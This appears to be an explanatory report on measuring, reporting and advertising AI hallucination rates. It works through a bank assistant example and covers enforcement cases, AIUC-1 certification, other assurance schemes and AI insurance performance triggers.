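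The audit also indicated why the tools hallucinated. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, often when the assistant misread relevant documents it had found. Poor retrieval was the most common cause for Lexis+ AI, contributing to 47% of its hallucinations. Lawyers using either tool therefore had good reason to read the cited cases in full, and those using Lexis+ AI also needed to check whether better cases existed.

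The search audit showed that a long list of sources is a poor sign of quality. You.com's research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer but left about two-thirds of them uncited.

The news audit tested competing products on the same questions, which provides a comparison that a company's figures for its own product cannot. The comparison showed that Gemini's sourcing was far worse than its rivals', although its accuracy was about the same. The audit also covered multiple languages, including Georgian and Norwegian. The broadcasters have asked AI developers to publish their own results regularly for each language and market.

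## Writing the audit report and advertising its result

Readers who did not see the bank's auditor at work can judge the audit only by its report. If the report leaves out how the auditor chose the questions or handled replies that were hard to score, they can't tell whether the 3% figure was measured carefully.

### What the report has to contain

In its submission on AI in finance, AIUC lists what an evidence package for a high-risk system could include, such as test conditions, acceptance criteria, limitations, exceptions and expiry dates. A hallucination audit also needs the details that determine the rate. The bank's report could look like this:

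| Item | Entry in the bank's report |
|---|---|
| Product | The assistant as customers used it in January, with the versions of the model, instructions, documents and filters |
| Operating envelope | Customers' questions about fees and card rules |
| Source of questions | A random draw from December's 50,000 questions, 360 routine and 40 unusual |
| Exclusions | Nine questions about a December outage, replaced by further random draws |
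| Definition of an error | A reply with at least one claim that is false or that the bank's documents do not support |
| Grading | Two people graded every reply and disagreed on ten, which an adjudicator settled |
| Counts | 288 correct answers, 12 hallucinated answers and 100 abstentions |
| Interval | 1.7% to 5.2% of all responses, at 95% confidence |
| Severity | Five minor errors, four moderate and three severe |
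| Failures | The full text of all 12 replies, with the evidence against each, and a separate list of 15 omissions |
| Fixes and retests | What the vendor changed, when, and the result of each retest |
| Expiry | After three months, or on a material change if that comes first |
| Payment | The bank paid a fixed fee that did not depend on the result |
| Control over publication | The vendor could point out factual mistakes, but neither it nor the bank could block the report |

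The last entry matters because a vendor that can block a report can publish only its good results, as it could by commissioning several audits and picking the best. Suppose ten vendors' products each have a true hallucination rate of 3%, and each vendor blocks any result above 2%. The public would probably see only one or two reports, all understating the rate. A report should therefore disclose any right to veto publication, even if nobody used it.

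Boards, supervisors and engineers need different amounts of detail, and AIUC suggests tailoring the package to each while keeping the evidence the same. The bank could publish a two-page summary and give the full list of failures only to the vendor, the certifier and the insurer. The summary should still include the counts and exclusions so readers can recalculate the rate.

### A finding the evidence supports

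The auditor could defend this finding:

> In January, the auditor put 400 questions to the bank's assistant, drawn at random from the questions customers asked in December. Twelve replies (3%) contained a statement that was false or that the bank's documents did not support. Allowing for sampling error, the rate for all the December questions was probably between 1.7% and 5.2%. Three of the 12 errors could have caused material loss to a customer. The assistant declined to answer 100 questions, so the error rate among the 300 it answered was 4%. These figures apply to the version tested.

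An advertisement needs a shorter statement. A sales page could say, "In an independent test in January, 12 of 400 replies contained a false or unsupported statement," and link to the rest.

The vendor gets "97% accurate" by subtracting the 3% failure rate from 100%, which counts the 100 abstentions as accurate answers. The assistant answered 288 of the 400 questions correctly, which is 72% of all the questions and 96% of those it attempted, and 15 of the correct answers left out an important fee. The subtraction also treats unsupported claims as inaccurate. Four of the 12 failures contained only unsupported claims, which may have been true. The slogan gives no date or version either, so a customer will take it to describe the current assistant.

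The claim "hallucination-free" is false because the audit found 12 hallucinations. It would be unsupported even if all 400 replies had been free of errors, since that result is compatible with a hallucination rate of up to about 0.75%. LexisNexis defended similar wording on the grounds that its links led to real documents. A vendor that means only that its links work should advertise that instead, because an auditor can check it.

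Advertising the assistant as "verified safe" would claim more than the audit tested. The auditor checked whether statements were true and supported. It did not test whether the assistant reveals other customers' details, helps fraudsters or gives bad investment advice. On the one part of safety it examined, it found three severe errors. The word "verified" also suggests that the auditor endorsed the product, when it only measured an error rate. The bank's contract with the auditor should require the auditor's approval for any advertisement that names the auditor.

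### Retesting after a fix

The vendor will want to correct the 12 wrong answers and have the auditor ask those questions again. If all 12 replies are now right, the vendor may want to report that the product either answered correctly or declined to answer each of the 400 questions, a hallucination rate of zero.

Retesting only the failures can lower the apparent error rate even if the vendor fixes nothing. Suppose the assistant always gets six of the 400 questions wrong and gets another 12 wrong half the time. In the first test it makes about 12 errors, six of each kind. When the auditor repeats those 12 questions, the assistant will get about three right by chance. The apparent error rate falls from 3% to about 2.25%, and further rounds would push it towards 1.5%.

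Repeating all 400 questions would remove this illusion. The assistant correctly answered six of the questions it sometimes gets wrong in the first test. It would get about three of those six wrong in the second test, bringing the total number of wrong answers back to about 12.

Even a real fix may correct the assistant's answers to the tested questions and few others. If the vendor adds the 12 correct answers to the assistant's instructions, the longer instructions could also cause new errors on the 388 questions it passed.

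The report should therefore give the retest of the 12 failures separately from the rate in a fresh random sample. An auditor could write, "All 12 failed questions passed in February. In a new sample of 400, seven replies contained hallucinations (1.8%, with an interval of 0.9% to 3.6%), none of them severe." A fall from 12 to seven could easily be due to chance, so the vendor should not advertise that it has nearly halved its error rate.

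### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance under ISAE 3000, an international standard for engagements other than audits and reviews of past financial information. For reasonable assurance, they collect enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then word the conclusion positively, as in "in our opinion, the statement is correct in all material respects". For limited assurance, they do less work, accept more risk and word the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing has come to their attention that causes them to believe the statement is materially wrong. Neither level is a guarantee, and the standard does not tie either to a fixed percentage.

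Suppose the vendor asks for reasonable assurance that the assistant's hallucination rate in January was below 5%. With 12 errors in 400 replies, the one-sided 95% limit is 4.7%, but one more error would raise it to just over 5%, and the two graders disagreed about ten replies. A careful auditor would want a larger sample before signing. No sample could justify reasonable assurance that the rate will stay below 5% after the vendor changes the model.

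Limited assurance is poorly suited to reporting a hallucination rate. An auditor who checked 20 replies and found no errors could truthfully write that nothing suggested a rate above 5%, although that result is compatible with a rate of up to 14%. Under the standard, auditors are expected to do enough work to make the assurance meaningful, but they use professional judgement to decide how much is enough, and the usual wording doesn't include the sample size.

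Accountants also do a third kind of work, called agreed-upon procedures, in which they carry out specified steps and report what they find without giving an opinion. This is probably the closest match for most hallucination audits. The auditor reports that it asked 400 questions and found 12 hallucinations, and the bank decides whether that is acceptable. A testing company that does this should not call the result "assurance" in the accountants' sense.

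### The Pieces Technologies settlement

Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company over its accuracy claims. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces patient data in real time. The company had advertised an error rate or "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000". Texas investigators concluded that the advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and that hospitals may have been misled about how accurate and safe the products were.

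The settlement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, a set of promises to the state, and no court ruled on the allegations. If Pieces advertises a metric for its generative AI, it must either disclose what the metric means and how it was calculated or hire an independent auditor to measure or substantiate the product's performance. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reports that Pieces must also make sure hospital staff know how far to rely on its products.

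Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, which lasts five years unless the state ends it early, as it can after one year. According to Legal Newsline, Pieces said there was no financial penalty. Texas did not publish its own estimate of the rate, so outsiders cannot tell from the settlement whether the figure was wrong or by how much.

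By the rule of three, Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe hallucination to support its advertised rate of about 1 per 100,000. If a clinician took five minutes over each summary, that would be 25,000 hours of work, or more than 12 years for one full-time reviewer. Even a check of 10,000 summaries that found none would support only an upper limit of 30 per 100,000. Finding one in 100,000 summaries would match the advertised rate almost exactly, but the true rate could still be nearly six times as high.

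An automated judge could read 300,000 summaries quickly. But even with a specificity of 99.9%, far higher than that of the published judges described earlier, it would wrongly flag about 300 summaries, when the advertised rate allows for no more than three real errors. People could review the flagged summaries, but Pieces would also need evidence that the judge rarely misses a severe error.

The disclosure terms address a more basic problem. A rate of "1 per 100,000" has no clear meaning unless the reader knows what is being counted. If it refers to individual statements and a summary contains 20 of them, the rate means about one severe error in every 5,000 summaries. A hospital also needs to know who decided which errors were severe. Disclosing the method would let the hospital see these choices, and an independent auditor could test whether the rate is accurate.

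### The Workado case

In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, brought a case over Workado's claim that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published their test results. Workado took its figure from the students' test on academic text, but sold the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing.

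The students had also tested non-academic text. Their best accuracy on it was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado ran no tests of its own for these conditions. The students' test may have been sound, and they had no stake in Workado's sales, but the figure Workado advertised did not apply to the product's actual use. The bank's vendor would make the same mistake if it advertised the 3% rate to a second bank with different documents.

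The FTC was also imprecise when it announced the case. It described 53% as the tool's "accuracy rate" on general content and compared the tool to a coin toss, but 53% is the share of AI-written texts the tool correctly identified. If that figure came from the same test as the 74.5%, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the tool also passed about 96% of the human texts, while a coin toss would pass about half. The advertised 98.3% was still far too high.

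Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars it from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines this as objective work by qualified people, using methods their profession accepts as accurate, and requires the evidence to be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness. Each violation of such an order can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088.

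The order also specifies which test records Workado must keep, and most of them would be useful in a hallucination audit:

- the test protocol, any changes to it and the reasons for the chosen metrics
- the test data, where it came from and why it suits the product's expected use
- the steps taken to keep test data separate from training data
- the statistical analysis, including counts of each kind of right and wrong result

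Workado must also keep any tests or complaints that cast doubt on a claim. A vendor under the same rule that commissioned five audits could not discard the four with the worst results.

Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing of Workado's detector. The FTC declined. It said that evidence can include independent tests, but that the order already dealt with the conduct in the complaint. A company can therefore meet the order with its own tests if they are good enough.

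### Regulatory action in 2026

Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) counts more than a dozen AI-related enforcement actions that the FTC has brought or resolved since late 2024. The law firm notes that the legal theory behind them is ordinary false advertising.

In July, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed AI accuracy policy aimed at companies that deliberately steer answers towards undisclosed goals. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that hallucinations and other inaccuracies caused by technical limits generally do not raise the same concerns for the FTC. This distinction probably does not protect a vendor that advertises a hallucination rate without evidence, since that is a performance claim like Workado's.

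Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public. Arizona's attorney general has also sued the company, over what it told people about ChatGPT's safety. These suits show the legal risk in a slogan such as "verified safe", although they are not about measured error rates. If a state challenged the bank's vendor over that slogan, the audit would be a poor defence, because it lists three severe errors.

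## How certifiers use hallucination tests

The vendor of the bank's assistant would like a certificate, because other banks can read a badge on a website faster than a report listing 12 wrong answers. A certifier has to reduce evidence such as the January audit to a pass or a fail. What those banks can learn about hallucinations from a pass depends on what the certifier requires and who does the testing.

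The vendor could apply for AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents that AIUC launched in 2025. The standard does not define "AI agent" (Zeltser, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*), so the vendor can decide whether its assistant counts as one. BlackLine, which makes software for finance departments, announced its AIUC-1 certification in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

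### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC attached the July 15, 2026 release of the standard to its submission to the Financial Stability Board. Three of the 51 requirements are specifically about hallucinations.

| Requirement | What the company must do | What this could mean at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| D001 | Put safeguards in place to prevent hallucinated outputs | A filter that blocks claims without a source |
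| D002 | Appoint outside experts to evaluate hallucinated outputs at least every three months | The January audit, repeated in April, July and October |
| E003 | Write a plan for hallucinations that cause customers substantial financial loss | A procedure for when the assistant tells a customer that a stolen card can wait |

For D001, AIUC suggests fact-checking tools, warnings on uncertain answers, citations for factual claims and checks on source reliability. A product can have all of these and still state falsehoods, as the bank's assistant would if it cited the outdated fee sheet.

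E003 covers a company's plan for responding to serious hallucinations. The plan should name the people responsible and set out how the company will tell customers, explain its corrections and, if necessary, freeze the system. AIUC lists "defining hallucination incident types" only as an optional measure, and the requirement sets no threshold for a "substantial" loss. A company could therefore have a plan without having decided which hallucinations are serious enough to trigger it. The bank could use the severity grades it agreed with its auditor to decide this.

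D002 is the requirement that concerns testing. Under it, the company should:

- appoint assessors with relevant technical skills, and keep records of their qualifications and independence
- define the scope and method of the tests, based on its own list of risks, and repeat them every quarter
- document the scope, the results and the fixes, and track how long the fixes take

The vendor's own list of risks matters because it can limit what an assessor tests. If the list mentioned wrong fees but not wrong advice about stolen cards, an assessor could follow it faithfully and never ask about stolen cards, where a false answer does the most harm.

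myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, a copy of the requirement on a site that collects compliance rules, shows what evidence AIUC expects. It is a single report, which must contain the risks tested, the method and findings, and a record of improvements with deadlines. The copy marks D002 as mandatory for products that generate text or speech.

### No published maximum error rate

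Neither D002 nor the copy of the evidence item sets a maximum hallucination rate, a minimum number of answers or a confidence level. D002 also does not define a hallucination or specify whether to count answers or claims.

Suppose three vendors have assistants with hallucination rates of 1%, 3% and 20%. Each hires a qualified assessor every quarter, documents the results and works through a list of fixes. All three could meet D002 as published. A vendor whose assessor asks only 20 questions a quarter could also meet it. Even if that vendor's assistant stayed the same all year and answered all 80 questions correctly, its hallucination rate could be as high as 3.7%.

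The July text contains one number about performance. Requirement E004, on who approves changes to the system, gives "+/-10% performance on evals" as an example of a change that needs formal approval. This threshold is not a pass mark, and it is ambiguous. If it means ten percentage points of accuracy, the bank's hallucination rate could rise from 3% to nearly 13% without requiring approval, but if it means a tenth of the error rate, a rise to 3.3% would require it.

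AIUC may well apply a pass mark that it does not publish. Jack Limebear of ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate, writes in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* that the process produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk and that companies get the certificate "upon passing". Outsiders cannot tell from this how many hallucinations a product can produce and still pass. AIUC can revise the standard every quarter, so buyers can check the authoritative online version for a threshold added since July.

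There is a reasonable case against setting a single maximum hallucination rate for every product. The same 400 responses from the bank's assistant gave rates of 2%, 3% and 9% under different counting rules. A vendor could also meet any fixed limit by choosing easy questions or making its product decline to answer more often. Errors also differ in severity, since a wrong drug dose is more serious than a wrong opening time.

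But AIUC could require each company to set its own limit before the test and disclose it with the method. The vendor could write: "In a random sample of at least 400 customer questions, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the share of hallucinated answers must be below 5%." The January result of 4.7% would pass, and another bank could decide whether 5% was good enough. AIUC already recommends that financial institutions record an acceptance criterion for their tests, so adding one to D002 would not be a large step.

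### From scoping to certificate

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, an auditing firm that does some of the certification work, describes the stages up to the audit. AIUC's submission describes the last stage.

| Stage | Who does it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Gap assessment | AIUC, with the vendor | They settle which agent to certify and compare its policies and safeguards with the standard |
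| Fixing the gaps | The vendor, with AIUC's help | The vendor adds missing policies, documents and technical safeguards |
| Technical evaluation | AIUC | AIUC tries to make the live product hallucinate, leak data or misuse its tools |
| Audit | An auditor that AIUC has accredited and the vendor has chosen | The auditor compares the evidence with the requirements |
| Certificate | AIUC | AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate |

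Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate, but AIUC states in its submission that it issues the certificate itself after reviewing the assessment. AIUC's account is probably more reliable because AIUC is describing its own procedure. Both accounts may be correct if the auditor decides whether the product conforms and AIUC then acts on that decision.

The auditor mostly examines processes. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the British standards company's role as an "Operational Controls Audit" of governance, policies, processes and controls. Direct evidence about what a product tells its users therefore comes mainly from AIUC's own tests.

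Those tests are adversarial, so even a detailed result would not estimate how often the bank's customers get false answers. The January audit would estimate that, and the vendor could submit the audit as evidence for D002. It has a qualified assessor, a written method and a record of fixes, but it would have all three even if it had found 60 hallucinations instead of 12. The audit would have to be repeated by April to meet the quarterly requirement.

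A certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests every quarter and a new audit every year. D002 does not specify what happens to the certificate if a quarterly test goes badly. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

Public records add little. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) covers a certified product that coaches sales staff. It lists the version of the standard and the date July 21, 2025, but it doesn't include test results or identify the model behind the product. A buyer would also have to ask whether the company had renewed the certificate since then.

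### What 5,835 tests show about ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs sells AI agents that talk to customers. According to Limebear, who works on the company's growth team, its agents "underwent 5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories" in the process of getting certified.

A reader can infer that the agents went through a lot of testing and that some of it concerned hallucinations, since D002 is mandatory for products that generate speech. The total does not reveal how many of the tests concerned hallucinations or how many the agents failed. Dividing it evenly would give about 417 tests per category, but nothing in Limebear's account suggests an even split. By the rule of three, the number makes a large difference even in the best case:

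| Hallucination tests among the 5,835 | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures |
|---|---|
| 50 | About 6% |
| 417 | About 0.7% |
| 2,000 | About 0.15% |

An overall pass rate also does not show how often the agents fail hallucination tests. Suppose they passed 99% of all the tests, leaving about 58 failures. The failure rate on hallucination tests would be 1% if the failures were spread evenly, but 14% if all 58 were among 417 hallucination tests.

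The tests may also overlap. Limebear writes that each simulation is modelled on a real AI incident. If 417 hallucination tests were variations on 20 incidents, and failures within an incident had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide only as much information as about 60 independent tests. Passing all 417 would then put an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate. That bound would apply to attacks of the kind AIUC used, and callers with ordinary questions might get fewer or different false answers.

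KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its AI platforms had earned the certificate after "more than 900 technical tests including hallucinations". ElevenLabs' total is more than six times as large, but that doesn't mean its agents hallucinate less. AIUC-1's requirements depend on what a product can do, so a voice agent may need more kinds of test. A buyer of either product should ask for the number of hallucination tests, the number of failures and a few examples of each. ElevenLabs probably has these figures, because Limebear says a company receives a full breakdown of the results at the end of the audit.

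The certificate also covers a platform that other companies configure. Limebear reports that customers who build on it start with up to 75% of the AIUC-1 requirements met, and that the Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified its own agent in four weeks. Shared safeguards can reasonably count for both the platform provider and its customer, but a bank that loaded its own documents into a certified platform would still need a separate hallucination test.

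### Who checks the certifier

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and offers insurance linked to them. The vendor chooses its auditor from AIUC's list. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, who argues that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step.

Zeltser compares AIUC-1 audits with credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. An agency that gave harsh ratings risked losing customers to a more generous rival, and this contributed to inflated ratings. An AIUC-1 auditor that examines evidence more strictly than its competitors could lose business in the same way.

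Competition among the auditors is growing. Schellman became the first accredited auditor in February 2026, and Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced its full accreditation in November. More choice should lower prices and waiting times, but it also helps vendors avoid strict auditors.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because they would bear losses on the products they certify. If AIUC certified an assistant that kept giving customers expensive false advice, it would face the resulting claims. This differs from rating agencies, which did not insure the bonds they rated.

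The strength of the incentive depends on how much AIUC could lose. According to *AIUC-1 Explained* by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, AIUC's exposure comes from commissions, some of them contingent, on policies that an insurance company carries. If so, bad certificates could cost AIUC part of its income, but the insurer would pay the claims. The incentive also doesn't apply to hallucinations that waste customers' time without leading to a claim, or to certified products whose vendors buy no insurance.

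A separate problem is that AIUC, by Schellman's account, helps the vendor close the gaps it has found and then tests the result. If AIUC advised the bank's vendor to add a filter that turned out to miss most false claims, a bad test result would reflect on AIUC's advice as well as on the product. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and does no consulting.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 forbids bodies that certify companies' management of AI from also providing consulting on it. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces this rule in its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which it uses to assess certifiers. The rule does not bind AIUC, because AIUC-1 is a certification for products.

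ElevenLabs also has two roles, as a certificate holder and as a "Technical Contributor" that helps shape the requirements for voice products. Standards bodies often rely on industry experts because few other people know the technology well enough, but a buyer should still know that a certified company helped shape the rules.

AIUC states in its submission that certifications "should inform, and never substitute for, institutional and supervisory judgment". It also warns that relying on a small number of assurance providers or test methods can create "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's hallucination tests missed a type of error, every product it certified could have that error.

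In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, which has more experience of supervising auditors. Together they offer what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) says the offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's established report on how a company protects data. The partnership partly answers Zeltser's earlier objection that AIUC-1 rests on AIUC's authority alone. However, it does not by itself separate AIUC's roles, and a SOC 2 report would not show whether an assistant quotes the right fee.

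These conflicts give buyers little reason to take AIUC's certificate on trust, though they don't show that its tests are lax. Publishing the hallucination results would do more to resolve that doubt than another accreditation would.

### Other schemes

Other schemes also touch on accuracy, but they examine different things.

| Scheme | Outputs or processes | What it establishes about hallucinations |
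|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Both | Someone outside the company tests for them every quarter |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Processes | The organisation has a system for managing AI risks |
| Singapore's assurance pilot | Outputs | How one application did on one set of tests |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Both | The provider has to declare a level of accuracy |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and reviews that govern an organisation's use of AI. The organisation decides what to measure, and the certifier checks that it has a working system for measuring it and acting on the results. A vendor whose assistant hallucinated in 20% of its answers could hold the certificate if it tracked the problem and had a plan to reduce it. The certificate may still be useful to the bank, because a vendor that records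 every change to its model and documents is more likely to tell the bank when a retest is due.

The rules for certifiers are stricter than AIUC's. ISO/IEC 42006, which BSI published in 2025, sets out the skills and impartiality a certifier needs, and national accreditation bodies check for both. BSI holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from American, Dutch and British bodies. Companies still choose and pay their certifiers, so the incentive Zeltser describes exists here too, but the organisation supervising the certifier does not sell the certificates.

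BSI also offers a performance assessment for language models, focused on their outputs. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, has a principle on accuracy. A principle describes what outputs should be like, but someone has to turn it into a test before it can be used to measure accuracy.

Singapore's pilot paired companies that use AI with specialist testers. AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025) describes one case, in which the testing firm Verify AI examined a multinational insurer's public chatbot on road safety. The firm used a language model to generate questions from the chatbot's knowledge base and checked the answers for hallucinations. It then asked more questions to see whether the chatbot was consistent and whether it refused questions it should have answered.

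Generating questions this way is quick and can cover every document in the store. However, the resulting test measures groundedness, so it would pass an answer taken from the bank's outdated fee sheet. The questions would also be more like the documents than like what customers type.

Verify AI used a technique called sequential model checking to prove that its evaluation was statistically correct. Sequential methods involve checking results as they arrive and stopping when there are enough to support a conclusion, which can save a lot of testing. Such a proof covers the calculation, but it cannot show that the questions were the ones drivers ask or that the knowledge base was right about road safety.

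The EU's AI Act is binding on the companies it covers. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The product's instructions must state its accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it, and the provider must have a quality management system. The Act sets no maximum error rate. For most high-risk uses, providers can assess their own products, so the accuracy figure they declare need not come from an independent test.

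These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a loan, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

The bank's assistant only answers questions about fees and card rules. That use is not on the list, so Article 15 would not apply. It would probably apply if the bank let the assistant assess customers' creditworthiness. The vendor would then have to declare an accuracy level for those assessments, and the 3% figure from January would not help, because none of the 400 questions involved assessing creditworthiness.

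## How insurers use hallucination tests

The bank can't prevent every wrong answer, so it may want insurance against the resulting claims. It can't count on the AI developer to pay. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Other developers offer comparable terms.

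An insurer could use the January audit at three points. First, it decides whether to insure the assistant. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a reprinted Financial Times article, reports that Chaucer, an insurer in the Lloyd's of London market, would turn down AI systems it judged too prone to breakdown. For that decision, the top of the bank's confidence interval (5.2%) matters more than the measured 3%. The insurer then sets the price and the limit (the most it will pay), for which it needs to know how many errors are severe. If the bank later makes a claim, the audit may serve as the baseline for deciding whether the assistant has got worse. A test of 400 replies may be large enough for deciding whether to insure the assistant but too small for detecting a later decline.

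### Forms of cover

Armilla is a Canadian company that issues policies on behalf of Lloyd's insurers. According to its *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, its liability policy covers third parties' financial losses from AI errors, inaccurate outputs and hallucinations, with limits of up to $25 million in total per insured company and $5 million per model. Armilla also evaluates AI models itself (Lloyd's, *Armilla AI*), so the company that tests a product may also be selling its insurance.

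Armilla also offers a performance warranty, in which a vendor promises its customer that an AI product will meet agreed measures and the warranty pays if it doesn't. One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty* (2024), a broker's sample term sheet, sets the premium at 3% to 5% of the product's subscription price and caps the payout at the product's annual cost. If the bank paid its vendor $200,000 a year, the warranty would cost $6,000 to $10,000 and pay up to $200,000. The assessment would cost another $10,000 to $20,000, which could be more than the premium.

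The sample terms excluded losses from inaccurate or incomplete data and from changes the vendor made to the model after the assessment. The bank's outdated fee sheet would probably fall under the first exclusion and the March model swap under the second. Terms may have changed since 2024, but a buyer should check for similar exclusions, because they remove coverage for two of the most likely causes of new errors.

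Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured AI performance since 2018 and now sells this cover as aiSure. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes cover for a vendor's guarantee to its customers, for a company's own losses and for lawsuits. The premium depends on the model's quality and the stability of its performance. In Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger* (2024), the head of Munich Re's AI insurance team said the cover can pay either for each error or when the error rate crosses a threshold, called a performance trigger.

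Mosaic, an insurer based in Bermuda, offers up to €15 million of cover with aiSure. It writes a separate threshold into each policy, such as detecting 98% of fraudulent transactions (The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*). Mosaic needs historical data comparing a model's predictions with what actually happened. A fraud detector produces such data because the bank eventually learns which payments were fraudulent. For a customer-service assistant, a hallucination audit has to supply the comparison, because a customer who reads the wrong fee may never report it.

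The third form of cover is linked to AIUC-1 certification. ElevenLabs (2026) announced in February that it was the first company with a live policy of this kind, covering its AI voice agents. CSIS puts the maximum cover at $50 million for each insured company. The announcement doesn't give the premium, the limit or the detailed test results. An insurer would need those results to estimate how many wrong answers the agents give.

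### Accuracy that falls from 95% to 85%

When Armilla launched its liability cover in 2025, it said the policy could pay if, for example, a chatbot went from giving correct information 95% of the time to 85%. A single mistake would not be enough, because the insurer had to judge that the AI had performed below initial expectations.

To apply this to the bank's assistant, the parties would first have to agree on whether abstentions count as failures. In January the assistant answered 72% of all questions correctly and 96% of those it attempted. If the contract used 96% as its baseline and the insurer later counted abstentions as failures, measured accuracy would fall by 24 percentage points even if the assistant had not changed.

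The parties also have to decide who measures the fall. In Armilla's example the insurer made the judgement, although it would save money by finding that nothing had changed. The bank has the opposite interest. An auditor that both sides chose before the loss would be more credible than either of them.

Both tests must draw on the same kind of questions. If the bank based its claim on a test of overdraft questions, which customers had complained about, accuracy would seem to have fallen since January's random sample even if the assistant had always been bad at overdrafts. The bank would also need stored replies from the period of the loss, because a vendor that learns of a serious fault will fix it, and a test of the live product a month later may find nothing.

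A flattering baseline helps the insured party because later results are more likely to fall short of it. A vendor that ran five audits and gave the insurer the best one would have a better figure to advertise and a better chance of triggering a payout.

Even with fair methods, sampling error can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the contract requires the insurer to pay if measured accuracy is 85% or lower. The table shows how often a test would trigger payment.

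| True accuracy at the time of the loss | Chance that a test of 100 replies triggers payment | Chance that a test of 400 replies triggers payment |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 22% | 4% |
| 85% | 54% | 52% |
| 83% | 74% | 87% |
| 80% | 92% | Over 99% |

If the insurer checks 100 replies, it would wrongly pay about one time in five when accuracy has fallen only to 88%, and wrongly refuse to pay about one time in four when accuracy has fallen to 83%. Checking 400 replies reduces both risks, but no sample size helps much when true accuracy is right at the threshold.

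The insurer could demand stronger evidence, such as 95% confidence that accuracy is below 85%. With 400 replies, it would then pay only if measured accuracy was 82% or lower. This makes the insurer less likely to pay because of an unlucky sample, but if true accuracy had fallen to 83%, it would refuse the bank's claim about two times in three. As with a pass mark, the contract should settle in advance which side bears this uncertainty.

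Some insurers intend to cover chance variation. Berger described a claim involving a fraud-detection model that, by chance, had received more difficult cases than its training data contained. Nobody had made a mistake, and Berger said Munich Re is in business to cover this randomness. That model's performance had actually dropped, however, whereas a sample of 400 replies can show a drop that the bank's customers never experienced.

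Accuracy can also fall when the product hasn't changed. A presentation from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguishes between a change in the inputs and a change in the relationship between inputs and correct outputs. At the bank, a rise in the share of unusual questions would be a change in the inputs, while the March fee increase changed the correct answer to questions about the fee. Berger said aiSure's error-rate trigger applies whatever the cause.

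A threshold can also leave a large drop in accuracy uncovered. If the assistant's accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, it would give 4,500 more wrong answers a month, but under a policy that covers only accuracy below 85%, the insurer would pay nothing.

### Whether Armilla still uses this trigger

Armilla still uses a performance trigger for at least some products, but its public descriptions don't make clear whether the trigger applies to chatbots. At the 2025 launch, the company advertised a "novel, broadly affirmative trigger" based on underperformance (Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance*). When it raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, it listed "measurable underperformance" alongside hallucination, inaccuracy and drift, which suggests that any one of them might be enough to trigger coverage (Armilla, 2026).

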